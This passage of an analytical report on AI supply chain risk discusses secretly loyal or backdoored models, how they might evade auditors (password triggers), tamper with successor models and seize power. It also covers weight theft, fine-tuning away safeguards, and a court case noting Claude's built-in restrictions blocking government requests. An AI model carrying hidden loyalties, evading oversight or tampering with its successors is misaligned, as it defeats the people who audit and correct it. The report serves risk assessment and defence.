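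Incorrigibility also gives auditors something else to look for. They might notice that a model resists changes to its goals even if they don't know whom it serves, and that alone would be a reason not to use it. An attacker could try to avoid the problem by tampering at the end of training, but companies keep updating their models after release, so training may never really end.

The loyalty would also have to be passed on to the next generation of models. If a company trains its next model from fresh random weights, nothing carries over in the weights, so the loyalty has to get in through training data or deliberate tampering. So far, researchers have shown that models can pass on simple preferences and backdoors through data, but they have not shown this for a strategic loyalty. Deliberate tampering would be more dependable than accidental inheritance, because a capable model could test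 its work and try again, but it would have to get past the company's defences each time. As a hypothetical example, if each generation had an 80% chance of passing the loyalty on unnoticed, there would be only about a 50% chance of it being passed on three times. The odds might improve as the models became better at tampering, or worsen if the company used its better models to check the training.

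### Five reasons for thinking defence is easier than it looks

People who worry about AI taking power are usually thinking of misalignment, in which training accidentally produces a harmful goal. Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are strictly easier to defend against than misalignment, for five reasons.

Defenders could copy the procedure an attacker uses to plant a loyalty, make loyal models of their own, learn what traces the procedure leaves, and look for those traces in other models. The attacker also needs a way to check that the loyalty took hold, and defenders might discover it. Banerjee describes this as a weak claim about what is possible. Defenders would have to guess the right procedure, which would be difficult if an AI researcher had invented a new one, and the attacker's check might be to type a password that nobody else knows.

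Another advantage is that a human attacker would probably need help with such a difficult job from a model that does research, and would have to ask for it in fairly plain language. The company could then focus on monitoring what people ask its models to do, which should remain possible even when the models' own work is too advanced to follow. This monitoring fails if the attacker instructs a stolen copy outside the company, or can delete the records, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October. There may also be no human request to find. Davidson includes misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, and a loyal model already in place can tamper with its successors without being asked.

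Models from different companies are also unlikely to have the same loyalties. A government that distrusted Claude could have Gemini and GPT check its work, whereas accidental misalignment might affect all three for the same reason. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, and weaker models may not detect a stronger one's deception. Companies would also be reluctant to let a rival's model inspect their research, which is where the tampering would happen. If several companies used the same poisoned data or starting model, their models might share a loyalty.

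Banerjee's fourth reason is that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A company can dismiss a disloyal researcher, prosecutors can charge them, and other companies can refuse to hire them. Misalignment, by contrast, can return with the next training run, because the conditions that produced it remain. The argument is much less reassuring about intelligence services, which can send someone else. Knowing whom the model serves is also not enough to identify the attacker, since anyone could train a model to serve a president who knew nothing about it. And defenders have to discover the attack while people can still retrain the model.

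The fifth reason is that there are few plausible principals. Banerjee counts about 25 who deserve high priority, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. Nobody could write a similar list of the goals a model might develop by accident. However, Lamerton and Roger's auditors rarely detected the loyalty even when they knew the principal, because they also needed to know what activated it. If there were 100 plausible activating conditions for each principal (again a made-up number), 25 principals would require 2,500 sets of audits and 2,000 would require 200,000. Automated auditors could probably manage 2,500. If only a secret password activated the loyalty, even 200,000 might find nothing.

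To get around the password problem, Banerjee suggests that a company with a complete and trustworthy record of its training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. If the password was in the data, this might reveal the password and what it does. The check would take a great deal of computing, and it wouldn't work against an attacker who had swapped the finished model for another.

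### Multiplying the five steps

Davidson's scenario requires the same five steps as any other supply chain attack. Somebody plants the loyalty, it escapes detection, the model gets to do the company's research, its successors seize power, and nobody can stop or reverse this. Nobody knows how likely each step is. For illustration, if each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Two people who disagree moderately about every step can therefore differ by a factor of about 3,000 on the likelihood of the whole scenario.

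The same attacker attempts all five steps, and one who is good enough to plant a loyalty unnoticed is probably good at the rest too. People tend to estimate each step separately, as if a new, average attacker attempted it each time, which makes the low figure easy to reach by mistake.

Suppose that one attacker in ten is an intelligence service with a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and the other nine are amateurs with a chance of about 1.1%. The average chance at each step is still 10%. But the average chance of completing all five steps is about 6%, almost 6,000 times what you get by multiplying the five averages. Nearly all of that 6% comes from the intelligence service, which completes all five steps 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

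The steps are also linked because a model that can hide a loyalty from auditors can probably hide its tampering from the people who monitor its research. Similarly, a careless company with weak control over its training data may also have weak control over which model it runs.

Repeated attempts would raise the chance of success, to 46% for twenty independent attempts with a 3% chance each. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a company that caught the first would tighten its security before the second. Defenders could also make several steps harder for an attacker at once. If companies learned to detect loyalties reliably, for example, they could use the same method on every successor model.

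These figures show that the risk isn't necessarily negligible just because five steps are necessary, but they don't estimate the actual risk. A better estimate would be based on how far particular attackers could get.

### When the attacker runs the company

Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states. Unlike most attackers, the head of an AI company already has access. Leaders can order training runs, use models without safeguards and waive security rules. AI will also replace them later than almost anyone else in the company, so they would still have that access when planting a loyalty in a model became worthwhile.

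Such a leader does not need malicious packages or poisoned websites, and would have almost the same opportunity to seize power if every weakness of that kind were fixed. Any estimate of how much supply chain vulnerabilities add to the risk of a seizure of power should therefore exclude the risk that leaders pose without them. A foreign intelligence service, by contrast, may be able to reach the model only through stolen credentials, a corrupted supplier or a recruited employee.

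The supply chain still matters in the leader's case because other people depend on the company. A government that buys the company's models can't establish what they will do by reading the weights or repeating the training, which lets the leader act in secret. An open order to make the models serve one person would probably lead to resignations and leaks, and the government could stop buying them. A hidden loyalty might need the help of only a few people, or of a single AI researcher without safeguards. It would also be easier to deny. Banerjee points out that a model could tamper with its successor without necessarily implicating the person who ordered it, and a leader could blame a hacker or poisoned web data.

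Plan A's record of training data would help against a leader only if the leader couldn't alter the record or decide what went into it. Banerjee proposes that independent teams approve each new main model, that the company keep a permanent record of these approvals, and that outsiders audit the process. A chief executive who can dismiss the teams and choose the auditors could get around all these safeguards, so at least some people with access to the records would have to answer to someone else.

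## Harm through infrastructure, military systems and stolen models

A model that has been tampered with could cause mass harm without doing AI research, for example by helping to black out a region or mislead an army. A stolen model might help somebody make a weapon.

### AI that advises and AI that controls

Power grids, waterworks, railways and hospitals are critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure quickly endangers the public. The danger from a tampered model in one of them depends largely on whether the model advises people or operates equipment itself.

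In their August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues describe a case in which a company that runs high-voltage power lines has bought an AI assistant to advise its operators. The assistant reads manuals, fault reports and notes on the grid's layout, and suggests what to do when something goes wrong. An attacker alters one of these sources or an update to the model. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation that looks like normal procedure. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms carries it out, which puts more stress on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other programs then reuse the same false information, and the repair takes longer.

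This attacker never touches the grid's controls, so the attack works only if an operator accepts bad advice. How well this protects the grid depends on whether the operator has the time and knowledge to disagree. The review warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It argues that an explanation is useful in a control room only if it helps the operator decide whether to trust the advice, override it or fall back on another method.

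A model that operates equipment can do harm without having to persuade anyone. Software can also pass on a bad decision almost at once, whereas failures that pass through physical connections often spread over hours.

However, causing serious damage on purpose takes detailed knowledge of the target. Thapa and colleagues note that attack techniques from office computing work on industrial equipment only if the attacker understands its protocols, the physical process and the engineering of the particular site. Someone who poisons a general-purpose model may not know any of this, or even which plants will use the model, so the backdoor would be more likely to cause a stoppage than an explosion.

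The review recommends separating advice from control and giving a model only narrow, reversible powers over anything dangerous. A model that can read a plant's sensors but can't send commands can still help find faults.

### Manual control, safety systems and recovery time

In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attack didn't involve AI, but staff who still knew how to work without the computers would probably respond the same way if a tampered model opened breakers. Thapa and colleagues stress that manual control is only useful in an emergency if people have practised it. A company that replaced most of its experienced operators with AI might have nobody left who could take over.

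Many plants also have safety equipment that works independently of the main controls, such as a mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure whatever the control software is doing. Safety equipment that runs on software is less dependable because attackers can target it too, as they did at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. AI could weaken this protection further. According to the review, neighbouring AI protection systems might react to each other and make a disturbance worse. If the same model ran both the controls and the safety system, a single backdoor might defeat both.

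The speed of the response matters as much as these barriers. Thapa and colleagues argue that operators should measure the time from the first unsafe behaviour to containment, including the time people take to confirm the alarm, find someone with authority and act. A detector that raises an alarm in one second is of little use if three people then need ten minutes each. They also find that it is often unclear whether the operator or the vendor has the authority to switch off a suspect model, and that few operators have a plan for incidents involving AI. Employees may also be using chatbots their company never approved, and investigators would have no record of the advice those chatbots gave.

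Whether an outage causes large losses depends on how long it lasts. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, or about $80 billion a day. A complete halt would have to last about 12 days to cost a trillion dollars, and a blackout that stopped a tenth of the economy would have to last about four months. Restarting computers or closing breakers takes far less time, even when technicians have to visit each machine, as they did after CrowdStrike's faulty update. An outage could last for months if an attack destroyed large transformers or other equipment that is slow to replace.

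An infrastructure attack could plausibly reach the legal threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, for instance by causing a regional blackout in very cold weather. A global catastrophe would require long outages in many places at once, and in most of them the damage would have to be lasting and the manual fallbacks would have to fail. An existential catastrophe is very hard to cause this way, because survivors could rebuild a power grid.

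Most of the argument about AI rests on hypothetical scenarios, such as the grid assistant. Of the 226 sources in the review, 157 concern new abilities to attack or defend and only 23 concern how failures spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on such cascades sparse, partly because cascades are hard to observe and test. They also caution that their counts measure what people have written about, not how often anything happens. The real attacks on physical equipment are evidence that hackers can reach it, but those attacks didn't go through a tampered model.

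### Hidden behaviour in military models

A government might act on one wrong assessment, so an attacker who wanted to affect a war might need to corrupt only one model. IAPS reports that over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily and that agencies are adopting it for intelligence analysis, software development and military operations. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes the model advance the attacker's interests. For example, a sabotaged model might overlook one type of ship in satellite images, while a subverted one might play down a threat whenever an analyst asked about a particular country.

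The attacker would have to tamper with the version the military runs, or with a model or dataset its supplier used to build it. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so a backdoor that had to download instructions would fail there. But an enemy writes some of the documents and messages that an intelligence model reads, and could put a backdoor's trigger in them.

Analysts normally compare several kinds of evidence, and officers can question a model's advice. These checks would be weaker if every agency used the same model, or if a weapon chose and attacked targets without a person's approval. One misdirected strike on a crowded building could kill more than 50 people.

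Tampering with military AI could cause a global catastrophe even if few systems failed, because a false warning or a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system registered reflected sunlight as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An attacker could try to produce such an error during a crisis, when officers would be more likely to believe it. But other sensors could contradict the warning, several people would have to believe it, and the country responsible would risk being caught in the war. Whether a nuclear war could permanently destroy humanity's prospects is a separate question, and tampering with AI would be only one of many ways to start one. The evidence for this risk consists of experiments on civilian models and reasoning about how wars begin.

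### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In March 2026, the US government excluded Anthropic from its military systems as a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about a vendor's influence over its own models. Nobody had found a backdoor or other hidden flaw in Claude.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

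The government's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told the court AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware.

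Anthropic rebutted the first of these worries with evidence that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not contest that evidence. The weights stay the same until the military replaces them with a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

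That risk is technically real, since ordinary tests might miss a backdoor, but it applies to every vendor. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

### Two courts and two definitions

On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The court read this to mean covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The court also found that the government had illegally punished the company for public criticism. Michael's conduct counted against the government, because two days after writing the memo he emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

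On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in the other case, which concerned the second, broader law. The majority read that law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the judges reasoned that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. They also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The California order describes one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government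 to fix the problem.

Judge Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so Henderson thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberately deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they interpret different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts do disagree about why the government acted. The appeals court found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of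 War*, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

The case is weak evidence that anyone will secretly tamper with military AI. Unlike a backdoor, a restriction that a supplier announces in a contract is something the customer can plan around or avoid by buying something else. But the government would have had the same difficulty inspecting the model if a foreign intelligence service had altered it without Anthropic's knowledge, and changing vendors wouldn't solve that. IAPS proposes exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and private specialists try to poison leading models. These would give the government better evidence about hidden flaws than it had in either case.

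### Stealing the weights

An attacker who copies a model's weights can use them anywhere, whatever happens later to the system they came from. The attacker needs access to just one place that holds a usable copy, such as a training cluster, a storage bucket or a cloud company's servers. A malicious software package on any of these could provide that access.

In a 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied how to prevent this. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels, which the table describes using the wording in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

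| Security level | Attacks it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Stopping the criminals behind the LiteLLM attacks would call for SL3, while stopping an intelligence service that made a model its top priority would call for SL5. A standard that Anthropic had adopted by 2025 falls between the two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard as protecting against criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state hacking. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to stop theft by states.

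The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Cathedral's agents didn't reach Anthropic's weights in October 2026. But a theft could have happened without becoming public, because a spy would keep it secret. The report also warns that current security may not be enough against sophisticated attackers and that some improvements, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

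Model weights are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave a company's servers can slow their theft. If each of Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion weights takes up one byte, the whole model is about a terabyte, and a connection that carries a billion bits a second could send it out in a little over two hours. Limiting outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that rate would lengthen the theft to about 96 days, giving defenders far more time to notice. But a server that answers customers has to send out some data, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking the model's answers for these hidden pieces, with the aim of stretching a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

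A thief could also take the methods that produced a model. RAND extended its framework to cover these methods and identified 44 ways to attack them. They are harder to protect than weights because they are spread around a company, in people's heads as well as in files. But someone who steals only the methods still needs the computing power to train a model.

### Losing the safeguards

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the California order. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate software looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. A thief who runs the weights on private machines avoids the last two. The trained restraint remains at first, but the thief can remove it by fine-tuning the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could then distribute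 the unrestricted version widely.

An attacker could also disable a model's safeguards without stealing the model. If the software that screens requests for help with weapons came from a corrupted package, it might let every request through. The company would probably notice that quickly, because it can test the filter by sending it forbidden requests. It might not notice a filter that failed only when a request included a password. In either case, the attacker would lose access once the company repaired the filter or closed the attacker's account, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the model.

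The worst use of a stolen model would probably be help with a biological weapon, since a disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. The model would have to provide help the user couldn't easily get elsewhere. Its advice could correct some mistakes, but the user would still need materials, laboratory skill, a way to produce and release the agent, and enough luck or secrecy to avoid arrest. A chemical or biological attack with more than 50 casualties is a plausible result. A pandemic with millions of deaths is possible but much less likely, because it also requires a suitable pathogen and a failure to contain it, and human extinction would require far more than that.

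### Whether a theft adds much when open models exist

Anyone can download capable models and remove their safeguards, and people regularly find jailbreaks for the models that companies keep private. A stolen model therefore adds risk only to the extent that it can do dangerous things that freely available models can't.

This objection is strong for ordinary models but weaker for a model that has just become able to help with a difficult step in making a weapon. If open models gain the same ability nine months later, a theft on the day the first model is finished would add nine months of danger, and a theft in the eighth month would add about one. Those months could matter a good deal if governments and laboratories were using them to prepare defences. The added risk would also last longer if the makers of open models kept dangerous knowledge out of them.

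Jailbreaks are in some respects less useful to an attacker than a model without safeguards. A company can see and report what a user asks, and can block a jailbreak once it finds out about it. Developing a weapon might take hundreds of questions over several months, and a user relying on jailbreaks could be caught at any of them, while someone with a stolen copy of the model can ask them all in private.

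The danger also depends on who steals the model. Intelligence services are the most able to defeat good security, and their governments already have scientists and weapons. They would have good reasons to keep a stolen model to themselves, and might use it mainly to catch up with a rival or improve their own hacking. A terrorist group would gain more from the model's advice on weapons but is much less likely to be able to steal it. The danger of mass killing is therefore greatest if a capable thief publishes the weights, sells them or loses them to someone else.

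## What the history of software attacks says about the worst case

Attacks by terrorists with stolen models and disastrous advice from grid assistants are still hypothetical, but people have attacked ordinary software for decades, and sceptics about catastrophe start from that history. Attackers, some of them working for governments with large budgets, have had millions of badly protected computers to choose from. Experts have warned of a digital Pearl Harbor since the 1990s, but no software attack has come anywhere near killing a million people or costing a trillion dollars. Anyone who expects a future attack to do so should therefore explain what has changed.

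### Two dozen costly events since 1998

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) compiles the first list of computer attack costs comparable to insurers' records of hurricane losses. Johansmeyer, a doctoral researcher at the University of Kent who also works in reinsurance, looked for events that hit a significant number of victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, excluding attacks on a single company. The search found 24 events from 1998 to 2024, with 93 cost estimates from 20 public sources. Where the estimates for an event disagreed, Johansmeyer judged which was most credible and adjusted it for inflation.

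The 24 figures add up to about $356 billion. An earlier count in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) covered 21 events and totaled $310 billion in 2023 dollars. The table shows the four most expensive events and three more recent ones.

| Event | Year | How it spread | Estimated cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | Mainly by email | $73 billion |
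| MyDoom | 2004 | Mainly by email | $72.8 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | Mainly by email | $39.6 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Mainly by email | $32.3 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Updates to accounting software, then from computer to computer | $13 billion |
| WannaCry | 2017 | From computer to computer, through a flaw in Windows | $5.2 billion |
| CrowdStrike | 2024 | A faulty update, with no attacker | $1.7 billion |

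About 82% of the losses occurred between 1998 and 2004. No event since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion, and the four events of 2023 and 2024 together cost about $5 billion. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer concludes that such events have become more frequent but smaller, and that economies can easily absorb them.

Johansmeyer admits that many of the individual figures are poor. For SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, which make up half the total, he relied on estimates from mi2g, a security firm whose critics accused it of spreading fear. For a 1998 virus called Chernobyl, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and Johansmeyer picked $1 billion by what he calls "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". Other figures are probably too low. The $1.6 billion for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American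 hospitals and pharmacies, is what its parent company expected to lose, so it leaves out the losses of everyone who went unpaid.

These errors would have to be enormous to change the overall conclusion. Even if SoBig had cost ten times the estimate, it would still have fallen short of a trillion dollars. Most of the 24 events wouldn't meet California's legal definition of a catastrophe, but 22 of them caused losses of at least a billion dollars.

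### NotPetya

NotPetya is the clearest case on the list of an attack through a supplier. In 2017 hackers from Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, broke into the servers of a small Ukrainian software company and hid malware in its accounting program, M.E.Doc. The malware locked computers and demanded $300, but the ransom was a cover. The attackers had little interest in collecting it and wanted to damage Ukraine's economy, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, another article by Johansmeyer.

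The malware soon spread to at least 65 countries. The drug company Merck lost nearly $2 billion and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Ukraine, the intended victim, lost about $560 million, or 0.5% of its annual output, which was only around a twentieth of the total damage.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost, $10 billion at the time, comes from the White House, which called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. It ranks tenth on Johansmeyer's list. Researchers at RAND gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, and Johansmeyer excluded both ends as outliers. Even the higher figure is less than $100 billion after adjusting for inflation.

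This case supports both sides. The attackers got into some of the world's largest companies through one small supplier, and the damage went far beyond what they apparently wanted. But even malware built to destroy data, released by a capable state during a conflict, barely affected the world economy.

### Damage that people can undo

Johansmeyer argues that this is because people can usually reverse the damage from a cyberattack. WannaCry infected computers in about 150 countries and cost $4 billion at the time, while Hurricane Ian cost around $100 billion despite being largely limited to Florida and the Carolinas. A technician can restore a computer from a backup, but repairing a flooded house takes builders, materials and months of work.

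Power cuts tend to last longer when equipment has to be replaced. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid left the equipment intact, so the power was back within about six hours. When Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in 2021, it destroyed over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers. Crews had to replace them one at a time, and 1.1 million people lost power for more than a week.

Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024, nearly as much as all 24 cyber events in 27 years. Johansmeyer argues that a society that copes with hurricanes every year can cope with an occasional attack like NotPetya.

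This is good evidence that countries can absorb attacks like those on the list. It's weaker evidence about other kinds of attacks, because attackers, unlike hurricanes, can choose their targets and try again after a failure. Reversing the damage also depends on having an intact copy to restore from. NotPetya wiped nearly all the servers that controlled access to Maersk's network, and the company rebuilt the network from a copy in Ghana that survived only because a power cut had taken it offline. An attacker who knew where the backups were could try to destroy them first.

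The ability to undo damage is a strong reason to doubt that an attack would cause a trillion-dollar outage, but a weak one to doubt that it would cause mass deaths, the theft of a dangerous model or a lasting seizure of power, because those harms can't be undone.

### Why attackers rarely want a catastrophe

Most attackers want money or secrets, and a catastrophe would bring them neither, because extortionists need victims who can still pay and spies, like the SolarWinds attackers, need to go unnoticed.

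Attackers who want to cause destruction have to worry about harming themselves. NotPetya reportedly also infected Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. Most large economies use much of the same software, so malware that spreads on its own is hard to keep out of its maker's country. A government that attacks also has to consider how its victims might retaliate.

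Somebody who only wants to hurt people can do it more easily without a computer. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers for several days, much longer than the outage caused by the cyberattack on Ukraine's grid.

Attacks also become less effective as defenders respond to them. The political scientist Max Smeets, whom Johansmeyer cites, calls cyber weapons short-lived and contrasts them with Kalashnikov rifles from the 1950s, which still work. Once an attack becomes public, companies repair the flaw it used. The email worms that caused most of the losses before 2005 would do much less damage today, because mail services block dangerous attachments and most computers install security updates automatically.

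Together, these reasons explain much of the record, but they also limit what we can learn from it. Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, estimates that attacks by states caused $40 billion in losses over 26 years, about a ninth of the total for all the events. The most capable attackers have therefore caused only a small part of the damage. If they held back because they had nothing to gain, they may be able to cause far greater losses than they have so far, and a country fighting for its survival might choose to do so.

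An attacker can also cause a catastrophe unintentionally. NotPetya's makers, for example, caused far more damage than they apparently intended. And the argument that attackers avoid harming themselves doesn't apply to the secret loyalties that Davidson and Banerjee worry about, because an attacker who succeeded with one would end up in power.

### XZ Utils

In 2024 somebody came close to getting a backdoor into a large share of the world's servers through XZ Utils, a small file-compression program included in most versions of Linux. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the program. From 2021 an account called Jia Tan contributed to it, while other accounts, probably under the same control, complained to Collin and pressed him to accept help. Collin eventually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish releases.

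In February 2024 Jia Tan used that authority to publish a version with a backdoor. The malicious code interfered with OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Anyone with a particular secret key could then run commands on an affected machine. Part of the code appeared only in the packaged release, so a programmer who read the public source repository would not have seen the whole attack.

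Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why a test version of Debian, a popular kind of Linux, had become slower. He noticed that logins were using more processing power than they should, traced the problem to XZ Utils, and published a warning on March 29. Linux distributors returned to older versions of XZ Utils within hours. The backdoor had reached test versions of several major distributions but few servers in regular use.

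A sceptic would say that the defences worked. An attacker spent more than two years gaining one volunteer's trust, and the attack then lasted only about a month. Test versions exist so that people like Freund can find problems before everyone else gets the software. Because the code was open, he could trace a slow login to its cause without asking anyone's permission, and users only had to install the previous version to fix the problem.

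The discovery also depended on luck. Freund wasn't looking for an attack, and he might not have noticed a more efficient backdoor. The makers of Ubuntu, another widely used kind of Linux, were about to publish a trial version of their next major release and postponed it to check for the malicious code. Alex Stamos, who later reviewed Cathedral's report on its break-in at Anthropic, said the backdoor could have given its creators a master key to hundreds of millions of computers. Someone else might have found it before it spread that far, but nobody had by the time Freund did.

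Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, though several observers suspect a government because the operation was so patient. We also don't know how many similar attempts have succeeded, since a backdoor that works only for the holder of a secret key may well go unnoticed. Even after Jia Tan's backdoor was discovered, it wasn't removed everywhere. In August 2025, researchers found it in at least 35 ready-made Linux packages on a public site, though these were mostly old test builds.

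The danger also depended on what Jia Tan planned to do. With access to millions of servers, the attacker could have stolen many secrets or wiped many disks. The result would have been a global catastrophe only if the attacker had wanted one and had done more damage than people could repair.

### What 27 quiet years can rule out

The absence of a global catastrophe in the 27 years from 1998 to 2024 is reassuring, but by itself it rules out surprisingly little. Suppose that each year has the same chance *p* of a global catastrophe from a software attack, whatever happened in other years. The chance of 27 years without one is then (1 − *p*)²⁷. To find the highest *p* that is reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians often ask which value would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

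(1 − *p*)²⁷ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) ≈ 10.5%.

A shortcut called the "rule of three" gives nearly the same answer. If something hasn't happened in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*, which is about 11% for 27 trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

An 11% annual chance of catastrophe would make at least one in the next decade more likely than not. The table shows how well the record fits that probability and others.

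| Chance of a catastrophe each year | Chance of 27 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 1% |
| 1% | 76% | 10% |
| 3% | 44% | 26% |
| 10.5% | 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 89% |

The record makes a 20% annual chance of catastrophe very hard to believe. It hardly helps us distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, although the difference greatly affects how much a government should spend on prevention. With the record alone, we would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

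The 11% bound is the level of risk above which such a clean record would be surprising. It doesn't mean that the risk is probably near 11%, or that there is a 95% chance that it's lower. The bound assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year and that a catastrophe in one year wouldn't affect the chance in the next. The method doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to count the years if it had happened.

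The cost of past attacks supports a much lower figure for catastrophes of the kind already on Johansmeyer's list. If trillion-dollar attacks were likely every year, we should have seen several that cost hundreds of billions, but the worst so far cost $73 billion. Ten of the 24 events cost $10 billion or more, including five above $20 billion and two above $70 billion. This roughly fits a pattern in which attacks ten times as costly are a tenth as common. If that pattern holds for larger attacks, we would expect one above $100 billion every 27 years and one above a trillion dollars every 270 years, so the annual chance of a trillion-dollar attack would be about 0.4%. The same method gives about 0.06% if we use only the years since 2009, in which NotPetya was the only event above $10 billion.

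These rough calculations extend a pattern far beyond the data. The pattern might overstate the risk of extreme losses if people disconnect their machines and recover before losses get that high. It might understate the risk if power, payments and communications fail together and this prevents people from repairing any of them. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has modelled an attack on the global financial system that costs $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer considers this unrealistic because it would be more than ten times as large as all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years combined. That record suggests such an attack is unlikely in any given year, but 25 years is too short to show that it can't happen.

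### Why losses in dollars say little about power

We could not have used Johansmeyer's list to foresee a slow seizure of power, because it measures what attacks cost businesses. SolarWinds isn't on the list, since the Irregular Warfare Initiative article puts its total economic cost below $200 million, a quarter of the amount needed to qualify. Yet the article describes the attack as far more serious for national security than for the economy.

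A secretly loyal model might cost its victims even less. It would have to work well, or people would stop using it. A company that used such a model to train later models could report record profits until the model acted on its loyalty. Financial losses would come too late to serve as a warning, and there might be none if whoever seized power kept the economy running.

The 27 quiet years also aren't evidence that this danger is small. In 2003, for example, no company used AI to develop AI, so a model couldn't have passed on a loyalty by training its successor. The risk of such a seizure could still be very low, but an argument for that would have to rest on how hard each step is.

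### Whether AI makes the past a poor guide

Ordinary attacks could also become more dangerous if AI does work that once required skilled people. If that change means only the past two years resemble the future, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 78% a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

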